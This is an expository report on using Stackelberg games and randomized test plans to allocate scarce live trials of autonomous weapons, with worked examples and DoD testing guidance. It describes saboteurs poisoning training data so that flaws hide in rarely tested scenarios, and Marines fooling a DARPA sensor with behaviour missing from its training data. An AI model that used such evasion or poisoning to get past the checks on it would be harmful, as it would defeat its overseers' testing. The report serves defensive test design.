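# Stackelberg games for allocating limited tests of autonomous weapons

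## Few trials, many scenarios and an opponent who chooses

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a course of action. The other, the follower, observes that commitment and chooses the reply that is best for itself. The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described the situation in 1934 for two firms, one of which sets its output before its rival does. In this century, security agencies have used the model to schedule guards and airport checkpoints. One proposal applies it to weapons testing. The tester, as leader, allocates a limited number of tests, and the follower is anyone or anything that can exploit what the tester leaves out.

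The proposal concerns weapons with autonomous functions. United States policy counts a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Many other weapons have narrower autonomous functions, such as finding a route or recognizing a vehicle. In a traditional system, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a human operator observes the conditions and adjusts the system to them. Autonomy makes testing harder because the system has to handle conditions without an operator, and testers have to find out which ones it can handle.

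In this report, a *scenario* is one specified set of test conditions, such as terrain, weather, targets and enemy countermeasures. A *trial* is one run of the weapon in one scenario, and the *test budget* is the number of trials the tester can run or the total amount the tester can spend on them. A *weakness* is a condition in which the weapon fails. A follower may choose to exploit a weakness, hide it or leave it unrepaired.

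### Counting the scenarios

Suppose that a tester describes the battlefield with only six features and allows each of them four values.

| Feature | Four values |
|---|---|
| Terrain | desert, forest, farmland, town |
| Weather | clear, rain, fog, snow |
| Light | noon, dusk, moonlight, darkness |
| Target | tank, truck, radar, missile launcher |
| Enemy countermeasure | none, decoys, camouflage, jamming |
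| Others nearby | nobody, civilians, friendly troops, both |

Every combination is a different scenario, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 4,096 of them. A test budget of 40 trials covers fewer than one in a hundred, and a single trial can miss a weakness. The *detection probability* is the chance that one trial in the right scenario reveals a weakness that is present. If that chance is one half, the tester needs five independent trials in the same scenario to have a better than 95 percent chance of revealing the weakness. Five trials in every scenario would require 20,480 trials.

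Six features are also far too few. The Department of Defense's guidebook lists ten for weather alone, including humidity, sun angle and visibility, and eight for terrain. At four values each, the weather features give over a million combinations, and weather and terrain together give about 69 billion. These counts leave out bystanders, wildlife, radio traffic, teammates and enemy actions. The department estimates that the possible conditions and scenarios "could easily be in the range of billions to trillions of combinations".

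Simulation eases part of the problem. The guidebook includes a method that uses fast computers to run the weapon's software through trillions of simulated scenarios. But the department regards simulation as a complement to live testing, because a simulation's assumptions may not match the real world. A simulator also leaves out any trick that its modelers did not think of. In what follows, the scarce resource is therefore the live trial, or any other test too expensive to run in every scenario.

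### How testers choose scenarios now

Testers usually choose scenarios using the design of experiments, a branch of statistics that began in agricultural research. The features in the table are *factors*, their values are *levels*, and whatever the tester measures, such as the distance at which the weapon recognizes a target, is the *response*. The statistician picks a small set of scenarios in which the levels of each factor are balanced. In a plan of 40 trials, each of four types of terrain might appear ten times, with the other factors varying within each group of ten. Comparing the average response across the four groups gives an estimate of the effect of terrain. The same 40 trials also give estimates for the other five factors, including weather and light. The result is a *fixed design*, a list of scenarios chosen in advance without using chance. Experimenters often shuffle the order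 of the trials so that they don't mistake a slow drift in the equipment for the effect of a factor, but the scenarios stay the same.

A tester can use a balanced list to infer results for scenarios that nobody ran, provided that the response follows a fairly regular pattern. That condition is doubtful for machine-learning components, which derive their behavior from data. The department warns that such components may have no underlying physical model for predicting their outputs, and that coverage is harder to achieve where small changes in conditions alter performance.

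Combinatorial testing instead aims to try every combination of a few factors at least once. In the six-factor example there are 240 possible pairs of levels from different factors, and a well-built list of about twenty scenarios can include them all. If fog and decoys together are enough to defeat the weapon, one of those trials will include both. But there are 1,280 ways to combine levels of three factors, and twenty trials can contain at most 400 of them, so they may well miss a weakness that needs fog, decoys and moonlight. If weaknesses were scattered at random, missing one would be a matter of luck, but an opponent who has seen the list can choose among the 880 or more combinations missing from it.

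Current American guidance draws on both approaches. The guidebook covers developmental testing, in which engineers look for faults in a system still under construction. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing, in which an independent agency tries the system in realistic conditions, and live-fire testing of what the system can survive and destroy. The manual came from the Pentagon's operational test office, which has since lost much of its staff. The manual's procedures center on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples. It defers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and generative AI until test procedures for them mature.

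Department regulations require what the guidebook calls scientific test and analysis techniques. The tester begins with the concerns of the people who will rely on the system, breaks the mission and the system into parts, and lists the inputs and outputs that matter. The tester uses these to build a test matrix, a table of planned runs that must fit the available resources. The department recommends sequential testing, in which testers use early results to plan later trials, and Bayesian statistics, which combines prior knowledge with new data. It also recommends automated searches of a simulated system for regions where performance changes quickly, which are good places for live trials. The department's manual lists combinatorial testing and fuzz testing, which feeds a system random and unexpected inputs, as examples of the science testers should draw on.

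The manual requires live-fire testing to include data poisoning, which means tampering with the data used to train or test a model, and evasion, which means deceiving the finished model. In the guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends simulated enemy forces that probe the system repeatedly and adapt as knowledge of it grows. The department also cautions that assumptions about an adversary's behavior may not match real threats.

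The manual also contains a safeguard against developers who know the test too well. Developers and testers share one set of test data so that both evaluate the model in the same way. The Department of Defense also requires an independent set that shares no items with the other sets and that testers keep from developers. This secrecy protects the choice of test conditions. The protection may be incomplete, because testers are to base the independent set on existing scenarios, such as those used in defense planning, and a well-informed developer might guess some of them.

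The manual appears to be unchanged since it was issued. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications* page listed no change number or change date for it in July 2026. The evidence that the guidebook is unchanged is weaker, because the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* showed no revision as of June 2026 but also has no entry for the guidebook's original publication.

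### Committing to probabilities

The game-theoretic proposal replaces the fixed list with a *randomized plan*, a set of probabilities from which the tester draws the scenarios actually run. The probability that a given scenario is run is its *coverage*. (In the guidebook the same word means the range of conditions under which testers understand the system, which is a different thing.)

A case with one trial and two scenarios, fog and decoys, shows why choosing tests at random might help. The opponent can rely on a weakness in one of the scenarios. If the tester always runs the fog scenario, the opponent relies on decoys and faces no risk of discovery. If the tester tosses a coin to choose the scenario, still running only one trial, each scenario has a coverage of one half. With a detection probability of 0.8, the opponent then faces a 40 percent chance of discovery whichever weakness it relies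 on.

*Commitment* means that the tester fixes the probabilities first and then follows the draw. A tester who tosses the coin but runs the fog scenario whatever the result, because fog is cheaper, has not committed. The follower may know the probabilities, from a published rule or from watching many test campaigns, but must not know the result of the draw before acting, because the follower would then be facing a fixed list again.

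The follower's *best response* is the choice that most benefits the follower, given the leader's commitment. For each possible set of probabilities, the tester works out what the follower would do and how much harm would result, then chooses the set that leads to the least harm. This commitment and the follower's best response to it form a *Stackelberg equilibrium*. The tester's expected loss when the follower best-responds is the *guaranteed loss*.

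Trials remain scarce even when a Stackelberg game is used to allocate them. If a tester spreads 40 trials evenly over 4,096 scenarios, each scenario has just under a 1 percent chance of being tested, and an opponent can ignore a risk that small. A useful plan has to concentrate trials on the scenarios where a weakness would do the most damage, or treat many similar scenarios as one. Both steps depend on judgments about the weapon that do not come from the game.

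Test planners already use chance for other purposes. Besides fuzz testing, the department recommends automatic domain randomization, in which software varies conditions such as lighting, terrain and sensor noise to produce more diverse scenarios than people would write by hand. In a Stackelberg plan, the probabilities are based on where the opponent would go if the tester looked less often in a given place. Some papers on driverless cars use "Stackelberg" for a game between vehicles inside one scenario, whereas here the game is about which scenarios to run.

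No published application of the idea to a real weapon program has been found. None of the 29 methods the department lists in the guidebook's summary table is a game of this kind. This is only weak evidence that no program uses the method, because a program that randomized its trials against an opponent would have good reason to keep that secret. Still, without published applications, the argument for the method has to rest on mathematics, computed models of other testing problems, experiments with people, field use in security and the general record of defense testing.

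### Four kinds of follower

The model has one follower, but that role can represent actors who differ greatly in what they want, what they know about the test plan and when they act.

An enemy usually prepares countermeasures after the weapon is in service. Enemy planners may use test reports, observation of the test range or captured equipment to learn which conditions the testers examined, and can then focus on untested conditions. They want the weapon to fail, so the contest is close to a *zero-sum game*, in which the follower gains exactly what the leader loses.

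Marines did this to a detection system, according to Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* also gives the main details. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, was developing the system to detect people approaching a squad, as part of the Squad X program. A squad of Marines supplied training data by walking around in front of the sensor for six days. On the seventh day the developers held a contest, which any Marine could win by touching the robot undetected. Eight tried, and the system detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 meters, two hid under a cardboard box, audibly giggling, and another held a stripped fir tree in front of him as he approached.

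The Marines knew the system had been trained on people walking, so they chose ways of moving that were absent from its training data. This was in effect a best response, though to training data rather than a test plan, and the system was a sensor, not a weapon. The account comes from one DARPA official, Phil Root, as Scharre retells it. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result was no guide to what such systems could do in 2023, and it is even less of one now. The story is useful as history because it shows how little effort a good response can take once people know what the developers have focused on.

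A developer who prepares for expected tests acts earlier, while the weapon is still changing. The developer wants to pass, and even honest engineers have limited time and tend to repair the faults they expect a tester to find. If they know that every trial will take place in clear weather, faults that appear only in fog may go unrepaired. The developer does not gain from a failure in battle, so this game is not zero-sum. Unlike in the contest with an enemy, the test plan can improve the weapon before the first trial by changing what the developer thinks is worth repairing.

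A saboteur who hides a flaw might be an employee, a supplier or an intruder with access to the training data. The saboteur might poison the data so that the weapon misreads one marking on a vehicle but otherwise behaves normally. Unlike an enemy, who has to find or guess at a weakness, the saboteur knows exactly where it is and chose the place with the testers in mind. If the saboteur knows the coverage of each scenario, the natural place to hide the flaw is a scenario with low coverage and high damage.

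The last follower is a failure process treated as worst case, although nobody chooses where the failures occur. Most weaknesses are *neutral failures*, whose location does not depend on the test plan. A sensor that cannot see through fog has that weakness whether or not the tester has scheduled a trial in fog. Because no one has reliable figures for how often each kind of failure occurs, a tester may still plan as though an opponent had placed the failure in the worst possible spot. The resulting plan limits the expected loss wherever the failure turns out to be. It can also waste trials on places where a malicious opponent would hide a failure but ordinary faults seldom occur. A tester with good records of past failures would often find more failures by using those records to choose trials.

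## The allocation game and how it is solved

The allocation game has a tester, a follower and a set of scenarios. The tester can run at most B trials and gives each scenario i a coverage cᵢ between 0 and 1. Each trial tests only one scenario, so the coverages can add up to at most B. The follower picks one scenario i and relies on a weakness there. If the tester runs that scenario, the trial reveals the weakness, engineers repair it, and the loss is zero. If not, the weakness goes undetected and the tester loses Vᵢ.

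Game theorists developed this model to allocate guards. *GUARD* (Krever, Černý and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard *security game*, in which a defender assigns limited resources to targets and an attacker picks one target. The payoffs depend only on whether the defender has covered that target. Here, scenarios replace targets and trials replace guards. We also assume for now that a trial never misses a weakness that is present.

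Suppose there are five scenarios and the tester can run two trials. A weakness that testing misses would cause losses of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 in scenarios 1 to 5, respectively. The unit could be dollars, vehicles or a planner's score. Doubling all five losses would not change the best coverages, so the tester only has to judge how bad the weaknesses are relative to one another.

Two obvious plans do equally badly. If the tester runs the two worst scenarios, 1 and 2, scenario 3 goes untested and the follower causes a loss of 6. No other fixed pair does better. If the tester instead picks two scenarios uniformly at random, each of the five has a coverage of 0.4. The follower relies on scenario 1, which goes untested 60 percent of the time, and the expected loss is again 6.

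### Finding the best probabilities

If the follower picks scenario i, the tester's expected loss is (1 − cᵢ)Vᵢ. In a zero-sum game the follower picks the scenario where this figure is highest. Call that highest figure L. The tester's problem is to minimize L, subject to these conditions:

- (1 − cᵢ)Vᵢ ≤ L for every scenario i
- c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ B, where n is the number of scenarios
- 0 ≤ cᵢ ≤ 1 for every scenario i

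This is a *linear program*, meaning that the quantity to minimize and all the conditions are sums of unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers. Ordinary software can solve linear programs with thousands of unknowns. In the example, the solution has coverages of 0.69, 0.61, 0.48, 0.22 and 0, and its guaranteed loss is 3.12, about half that of the two obvious plans.

The unknowns here are the coverages of single scenarios, although the tester finally runs a whole list. With 4,096 scenarios and 40 trials, there are more than 10⁹⁶ possible lists, far too many to work with, but only 4,096 coverages. *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) introduced this compact form for problems such as assigning air marshals to flights. It works because the loss depends only on which scenario the follower picks and whether the tester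 ran that scenario.

### Solving the game step by step

Kiekintveld and colleagues also found a faster method, ORIGAMI (Optimizing Resources in Games using Maximal Indifference). It ranks the scenarios by how attractive each would be to the follower if the tester ran no trials. The tester adds coverage to the first scenario until it is no more attractive than the second, then raises the coverage of both, keeping the follower indifferent between them, until they are no more attractive than the third, and so on down the list.

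In the zero-sum example, lowering the expected loss in scenario i to L requires a coverage of 1 − L/Vᵢ, which determines how many trials each step needs.

| Worst remaining loss | Coverage of scenarios 1 to 5 | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.20, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.40, 0.25, 0, 0, 0 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.60, 0.50, 0.33, 0, 0 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 0.80, 0.75, 0.67, 0.50, 0 | 2.72 |

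Two trials are enough to lower the highest expected loss to 4 but not to 2. At 4, the tester has 0.57 of a trial left and four scenarios are equally attractive to the adversary. ORIGAMI divides the remainder among those four in proportion to 1/Vᵢ, so their expected losses stay equal as they fall. Scenario 4 gets 0.22 of a trial and scenario 1 only 0.09, because lowering a small loss by a given amount takes more coverage. The budget runs out when the expected loss in all four is 3.12.

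Scenario 5 gets no trials because the tester would lose only 2 from a weakness there, even with no testing. This is the right choice only if the tester has judged the losses correctly. If the true loss were 9, a follower who knew this would pick scenario 5, and the tester would lose that amount.

ORIGAMI has a second stopping rule, for the case in which some scenario reaches a coverage of 1. More trials cannot make that scenario any less attractive, so there is nothing to gain by pushing the others below it. In the example this would take five trials. It can happen much sooner if the follower gains something even when a trial exposes the weakness, for instance because engineers can repair it only in part. (Anyone programming the method should follow the paper's prose for the first stopping rule, because the printed pseudocode has the comparison with the remaining budget the wrong way round.)

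In the example, a tester using a fixed list would need four trials to do better than a randomized plan does with two, because three trials still leave scenario 4 untested, at a loss of 4. A third trial would reduce the randomized plan's guaranteed loss from 3.12 to 1.75.

Computing time is unlikely to be an obstacle. Kiekintveld and colleagues solved a game with a million targets and 10,000 resources in about an hour and a half, in a single run on a 2009 computer, and a test agency would need far longer than that to estimate credible losses for a million targets.

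### Drawing the trials

The tester has to convert the coverages into probabilities for pairs of scenarios, because it is impossible to run 0.69 of a scenario. Drawing each scenario separately would not work, because the tester might end up with four scenarios or none.

*Systematic sampling* solves this. The tester lays the coverages end to end on a line of length 2, so that scenario 1 occupies the stretch from 0 to 0.69, scenario 2 from 0.69 to 1.30, scenario 3 from 1.30 to 1.78, and scenario 4 from 1.78 to 2. The tester then draws a random number between 0 and 1, and runs the scenario at that point and the one at the point one unit further along. If the number is 0.50, the points are 0.50 and 1.50, so the tester runs scenarios 1 and 3. No stretch is longer than 1, so the two points never fall in the same scenario.

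| Scenarios run | Probability | Largest loss left open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.30 | 6 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.39 | 8 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.09 | 10 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.22 | 10 |

Scenario 1 appears in the first two rows, whose probabilities add up to its coverage of 0.69. Every other scenario's coverage is likewise the total probability of the rows in which it appears.

Kiekintveld and colleagues proved that if the resources are identical and each can go to any one target, then for any coverages that meet the limits, some set of probabilities over whole lists will produce them. The proof fails if a single resource covers several targets together. Suppose one day on a test range can cover either scenarios 1 and 2 or scenarios 2 and 3. A tester with a single day cannot give scenarios 1 and 3 a coverage of one half each and leave scenario 2 uncovered, because both options include scenario 2.

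### A follower with aims of its own

An enemy's gain from an undetected weakness may be close to the tester's loss, but a developer's gain is not, so the follower needs separate payoffs. Let Gᵢ be the follower's gain if weakness i goes undetected and Pᵢ its penalty if a trial reveals the weakness. The follower's expected payoff from scenario i is (1 − cᵢ)Gᵢ − cᵢPᵢ. The follower picks the scenario with the highest expected payoff, which need not be the one where the tester loses most.

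*Computing the optimal strategy to commit to* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2006) shows how to solve such games with one linear program for each choice open to the follower. The tester first supposes that the follower will pick scenario 1 and finds the coverages that minimize the loss there, provided that the follower's expected payoff from scenario 1 is at least as high as from any other scenario. The tester then does the same for each other scenario. Some of the programs may have no solution, because no coverages possible with the available tests would lead the follower to that scenario. Among the remaining programs, the tester uses the solution with the smallest loss.

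In another version of the five-scenario example, the developer will leave one fault unrepaired. Every repair costs the developer 1. If a trial reveals the fault, the developer must repair it and gains nothing. The expected payoff from leaving fault i is therefore 1 − cᵢ, so the developer chooses the scenario with the least coverage. For scenario 5 to be the best response, no other scenario can have less coverage. With two trials, the tester can therefore give scenario 5 at most 0.4, which requires giving every scenario 0.4. The expected loss is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The other four programs give the same coverages, with losses of 2.4, 3.6, 4.8 and 6, so the tester keeps the plan with a loss of 1.2.

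This is the same plan of picking two scenarios at random that lost 6 against an enemy. It is the best plan against this developer, but the loss of 1.2 depends on how ties are broken. All five scenarios are equally attractive to the developer, and the calculation assumes that the developer breaks the tie in the tester's favor by leaving the least harmful fault. This assumption makes the equilibrium a *strong* Stackelberg equilibrium. Kiekintveld and colleagues adopted it partly because a strong equilibrium always exists, whereas one with ties broken against the leader may not. The tester can usually remove the tie with little extra loss. Taking 0.04 of coverage from scenario 5 and giving 0.01 to each of the other four makes scenario 5 the developer's only best response and raises the loss from 1.2 to 1.28.

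Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, warn that such ties are common, because good plans tend to make several options equally attractive to the follower. They proved that if a follower splits its choices evenly among the tied options, the convention overstates the plan's value by the gap between the best of those options and their average. In the developer example, the average loss is 3.6, three times the 1.2 that the tester expected. In their model of a defended computer network, the convention overstated the plan's value by about half a point with one set of vulnerability scores and roughly 17 points with another. Adjusting the plan slightly doesn't help much against followers who make mistakes, since they may not notice a small difference. The zero-sum plan avoids this problem because the tester loses 3.12 in each of its four tied scenarios.

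The tester therefore has to decide how far to trust a model of the developer. Under the zero-sum plan, this developer would leave the fault in scenario 5, which that plan never tests, and the tester would lose 2. That is worse than 1.2, but the zero-sum plan limits the expected loss to 3.12 against any follower who picks one weakness without seeing the draw, whatever that follower wants. Under the plan made for the developer, the tester can lose 6 if the follower is an enemy.

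A tester unsure which kind of follower it faces can put a probability on each kind and look for the best plan overall. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, note that finding this plan is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. In 2011, exact methods were practical only for small security games.

### What the follower sees before choosing

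The guaranteed loss of 3.12 holds if the follower knows the coverages but has to choose before the draw, or never learns its result. If the follower sees which two scenarios the tester ran, it will rely on the worst weakness left open, and the last column of the table of pairs gives the resulting loss. The average of these losses, weighted by their probabilities, is 8.03. The fixed plan of running scenarios 1 and 2 loses 6 whether or not the follower sees it, so the randomized plan is worse when the follower sees the draw.

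Other probabilities would not help either. Any two trials leave at least one of scenarios 1, 2 and 3 open, so a follower who sees the draw can always cause a loss of 6 or more. The fixed list limits the loss to exactly 6, so no plan can beat it against such a follower. With the same coverages, the tester can lower the average loss somewhat below 8.03 by pairing the scenarios differently. For example, running scenarios 1 and 2 together with probability 0.52, 1 and 3 with 0.17, 2 and 3 with 0.09, and 3 and 4 with 0.22 lowers it to 7.58. The choice of pairs makes no difference against a follower who cannot see the draw.

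The two figures for the randomized plan differ in whether the follower picks a scenario before or after seeing the draw. The 3.12 is the *worst expected loss*, where the tester averages the loss over the draws for each scenario and the follower then picks the scenario with the highest average. The 8.03 is the *expected worst loss*, where the follower picks the worst scenario after each draw and the resulting losses are then averaged. The expected worst loss is never smaller than the worst expected loss, because a follower who sees the draw can always ignore it. A fixed plan has only one possible list, so the two figures are equal.

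If there is some chance that the follower learns the result of the draw, the tester's expected loss lies between 3.12 and 8.03, and the randomized plan beats the fixed one as long as that chance is below about 59 percent. The randomized plan is also vulnerable to a follower who can watch the first trial and change its choice before the second. Suppose the tester draws a pair using systematic sampling and runs the two scenarios in random order. The first trial then reveals a good deal about the second. If the first is scenario 4, for instance, the second must be scenario 2, and scenario 1 will certainly go untested. The expected loss against this follower is 5.78, so the randomized plan keeps almost none of its advantage over the fixed one.

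Whether randomizing helps therefore depends on when each follower acts. A developer or a saboteur usually has to act before the trials, and the tester can wait until after that to choose the scenarios at random. An enemy can wait for the results, so randomizing helps against an enemy only if the list of scenarios the tester ran stays secret.

Even if the draw stays secret, 3.12 is an average over possible draws, and a weapon program draws only once. If the enemy relies on scenario 1, there is a 31 percent chance that the tester did not run it, and the loss is then 10. Under the fixed plan, the loss is never more than 6. The linear program minimizes only the average loss, so a tester who could accept a loss of 6 but not 10 might reasonably prefer the fixed plan.

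### What commitment is worth

Korzhyk and colleagues use a small example game in which each player has two unnamed choices. The game fits a tester and a developer well. The tester decides whether to run an expensive trial, and the developer decides whether to repair a fault beforehand. Each cell lists the tester's payoff first.

| | Developer leaves the fault | Developer repairs it |
|---|---|---|
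| Tester skips the trial | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Tester runs the trial | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Running the trial lowers the tester's payoff by 1 whatever the developer does, so a tester who cannot commit will skip it. The developer can predict this and leaves the fault, which gives the tester a payoff of 1. This pair of choices is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone.

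If the tester can commit to running the trial, the developer does better by repairing the fault, and the tester gets 2. The tester does better still by committing to run the trial with probability one half. The developer's expected payoff is then one half whether or not it repairs the fault. If it breaks the tie by repairing, the tester gets 2.5, because the fault is still repaired but the tester runs the trial only half the time. A probability slightly above one half makes repair the developer's only best response.

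Once the developer has repaired the fault, the tester would save money by canceling the trial, even when the draw calls for it. A developer who expects the trial to be canceled will not make the repair. A test agency would therefore need some way to bind itself to its commitment, such as a draw that outsiders can verify later.

von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that the advantage is general. Taken as a set, the leader's equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as its payoffs in any Nash equilibrium of the game without commitment. They are also at least as high as in a correlated equilibrium, in which the players coordinate through a shared signal. The leader must be free to commit to probabilities. A player who commits to a fixed choice in rock, paper, scissors always loses, as Kiekintveld and colleagues point out. A follow-up paper, *On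 the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016), covers the case in which the best commitment is a fixed choice. Except in games with special coincidences among the payoffs, that choice and the follower's reply already form a Nash equilibrium. In such a case the tester gets nothing from committing that it could not also have had in an equilibrium without commitment.

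These results leave open how large the advantage is. In the zero-sum example it is nothing at all.

### When the probabilities can stay secret

So far the follower has known the coverages. In practice, a tester may not know whether anyone outside has worked them out, and the best plan against a follower who knows them could be wrong against one who doesn't.

In a zero-sum game, it makes no difference to the tester whether the follower sees the plan. John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that the best plan to announce is also a best plan when both sides choose in secret, and Krever and colleagues give the corresponding result for the leader in a Stackelberg game. The five scenarios show why. Suppose the follower also randomizes, choosing scenarios 1 to 4 with probabilities 0.16, 0.19, 0.26 and 0.39, in proportion to 1/Vᵢ. Each of the four then contributes 1.56 to the tester's expected loss,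 for a total of 6.23 without any trials. A trial in any of them removes 1.56, so two trials remove at most 3.12 and leave at least 3.12, whichever scenarios the tester chooses. The follower can therefore cause an expected loss of at least 3.12 without knowing the plan, and the tester can limit the loss to 3.12 even after publishing it.

Korzhyk and colleagues extended part of this to games that are not zero-sum. They proved that the leader's strong Stackelberg plan is also a Nash plan, which means that it is a best response to some equilibrium choice by a follower who cannot see the probabilities. If there are several Nash plans, the tester can use any of them without having to guess which equilibrium the follower has in mind. The proof requires three conditions:

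- Running a scenario helps the tester and hurts the follower if the follower has picked that scenario, and scenarios that the follower hasn't picked do not affect the payoffs.
- If the tester can cover a group of scenarios with one resource, it can also cover any smaller part of that group.
- The follower picks only one scenario.

The developer who leaves one fault unrepaired meets all three. A coverage of 0.4 everywhere is right whether or not the developer knows the coverages, but the loss differs. If the coverages are public, the tester can nudge the developer toward scenario 5 and lose about 1.2. If they are secret, the nudge has no effect. In equilibrium the developer then spreads its choices across all five faults and the expected loss is 2.63, so a tester in this position would want to publish its coverages.

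The first condition fails in the game with the expensive trial because running that trial lowers the tester's payoff whatever the developer does. The tester should therefore run it half the time if the developer can see the commitment, and never otherwise. The condition is easier to meet when the trial budget is already set aside and skipping a trial saves nothing.

For the second condition, Korzhyk and colleagues give a counterexample that applies easily to a test range. The range has time for one session, which must cover either scenarios 1 and 2 or scenarios 3 and 4. The follower has no interest in scenarios 3 and 4 and slightly prefers scenario 1 to scenario 2. The tester is much better off if the follower picks scenario 1. But coverage reduces the appeal of scenario 1 faster than that of scenario 2, so the follower would switch to scenario 2 if the tester ran the first session more than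 half the time. If the follower can see the probabilities, the tester should therefore run each session half the time. If the follower cannot see them, the tester should always run the first session. This conflict disappears if the tester can run scenario 2 alone. Airport checkpoints meet the condition because each covers a single place, but air marshals do not, because they have to fly complete round trips.

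It is harder to establish how often a violation matters in practice. When Korzhyk and colleagues dropped the second condition in games they solved by computer, the Stackelberg plan almost always remained a Nash plan. How often this happens depends on how researchers generate the games. Krever and colleagues proved that in security games with random payoffs, the defender can do nearly as well as possible with very few resources. They consider this unlikely in realistic settings. A tester should check whether the result holds for its own losses before relying on it.

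The third condition is the most doubtful for weapons. Korzhyk and colleagues found that when an attacker could strike several targets at once, the Stackelberg plan was not a Nash plan in a relatively large number of their games. Similarly, a developer short of time may leave many faults unrepaired, and an enemy can combine fog with decoys. In those cases, unless the game is close to zero-sum, the tester has to find out whether the follower knows the probabilities before choosing a plan.

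## What changes when the scarce resource is a test

The allocation game treats a trial as if it were a guard, but the two differ in several ways. A guard protects one target, while a trial can miss a weakness that is present or reveal several at once. Guards all cost about the same, but some trials cost many times more than others. Safety rules also forbid certain combinations of trials. Finally, the tester learns the result of one trial before running the next, whereas a guard's schedule is complete before the shift starts. Each difference changes the mathematics, and some make the best plan much harder to compute.

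### Trials that miss

Suppose the detection probability is p. If the tester runs at most one trial in scenario i, the expected loss there is (1 − pcᵢ)Vᵢ, so lowering it to L requires a coverage of (1 − L/Vᵢ)/p. At p = 0.5, each reduction requires twice the coverage it does at p = 1. In the five-scenario example with two trials, the best coverages become 0.98, 0.72, 0.30, 0 and 0, and the guaranteed loss rises from 3.12 to 5.11.

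The best fixed plan is still to run scenarios 1 and 2, and it still loses 6 because the follower relies on scenario 3, which has no trial. Randomizing therefore reduces the loss by much less than it did when trials never missed.

| Detection probability | Randomized plan | Best fixed plan | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.12 | 6 | 2.88 |
| 0.8 | 3.74 | 6 | 2.26 |
| 0.5 | 5.11 | 6 | 0.89 |
| 0.3 | 6.35 | 7 | 0.65 |

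Once trials can miss, it may be worth running the same scenario twice. If the trials miss independently, n of them reveal the weakness with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.5, one trial in scenario 1 lowers the expected loss there by 5, and a second lowers it by only 2.5 more, because it helps only when the first one missed. With two trials, the tester never repeats a scenario. With three, the best plan averages 1.37 trials in scenario 1, 0.98 in scenario 2 and 0.64 in scenario 3. Its guaranteed loss is 4.07, compared with 5 for the best fixed list. Systematic sampling still works, because a stretch of length 1.37 always contains one of the points and contains a second 37 percent of the time.

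The formula relies heavily on the trials being independent. Five independent trials at p = 0.5 reveal a weakness 97 percent of the time. But p = 0.5 could also mean that half of all such weaknesses show up in every trial and the other half never do, perhaps because the instruments on the range do not record the effect. In that case five trials do no better than one. Software usually gives the same output for the same input, so repeating a trial adds a new chance of detection only as far as wind, light or the position of the target has changed. A tester who has measured p from single trials therefore can't be sure that repeating them will help as much as the formula predicts.

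### Results that arrive one at a time

A tester who runs a trial in fog and finds no fault should think it less likely that the fault occurs in fog. Search theory deals with this situation. *A Classical Search Game in Discrete Locations* (Clarkson, Lin and Glazebrook, 2021) analyzes a game in which a hider picks one of n locations and a searcher looks in one location after another. A look in location i takes time tᵢ and finds the hider, if present, with probability qᵢ. The searcher tries to minimize the expected time until detection, and the hider tries to maximize it. In weapons testing, the locations are scenarios and each look is a trial.

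If the searcher knew how likely the hider was to be in each location, the best rule would be to multiply the current probability of each location by qᵢ, divide by tᵢ, and look where the result is highest. Suppose a fault is in scenario A with probability 0.6 and in scenario B with probability 0.4, each trial takes a day, and the detection probability is 0.5. The results are 0.30 for A and 0.20 for B, so the tester runs A. If that trial finds nothing, the probability of A falls to 0.43 and that of B rises to 0.57, so the tester runs B next.

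The hider does not announce these probabilities, which makes the problem a game. Clarkson and colleagues proved that both sides have optimal strategies. The hider's gives every location a positive probability, and the searcher's requires choosing at random among at most n sequences of looks. *Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations* (Clarkson and Lin, 2023) describes a simple strategy for the hider, which is to choose each location with a probability proportional to tᵢ/qᵢ. This strategy is optimal in some special cases, and earlier numerical work on two locations found it a decent approximation even when it wasn't optimal. A saboteur following it would be four times as likely to hide a flaw in a scenario that takes two days to test and has a detection probability of 0.4 as in one that takes a day and has a probability of 0.8.

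With five identical scenarios, one-day trials and a detection probability of one half, finding a weakness takes 8 days on average if both sides play well. If the weakness could move after every failed trial, it would take 10. A software update between trials might move it by repairing one fault and introducing another.

In some of these games, the searcher gains nothing from randomizing. If a fault is in one of two scenarios, A or B, and one-day trials never miss it, a searcher who always runs A first needs two days to find a fault in B. Tossing a coin for the order reduces the average to 1.5 days wherever the fault is. If each trial instead misses the fault half the time, the fixed order A, B, B, followed by alternating A and B, finds it in 3.5 days on average in either scenario, and no randomized plan can guarantee a lower average. Bui, Lidbetter and Lin (2023), in *Optimal Pure Strategies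 for a Discrete Search Game*, identify several cases in which a single fixed sequence is optimal and several in which none is. They see a practical advantage in a fixed sequence because searchers may second-guess a randomly chosen one when it goes badly.

These results need some adjustment before they apply to testing a weapon. The payoff is how long the search takes, so a severe weakness counts no more than a mild one. The search also continues until it succeeds, whereas a tester usually has a deadline. Clarkson and colleagues cite earlier work by Lin and Singham, who found a single strategy that gives the searcher the best chance of success whatever the deadline.

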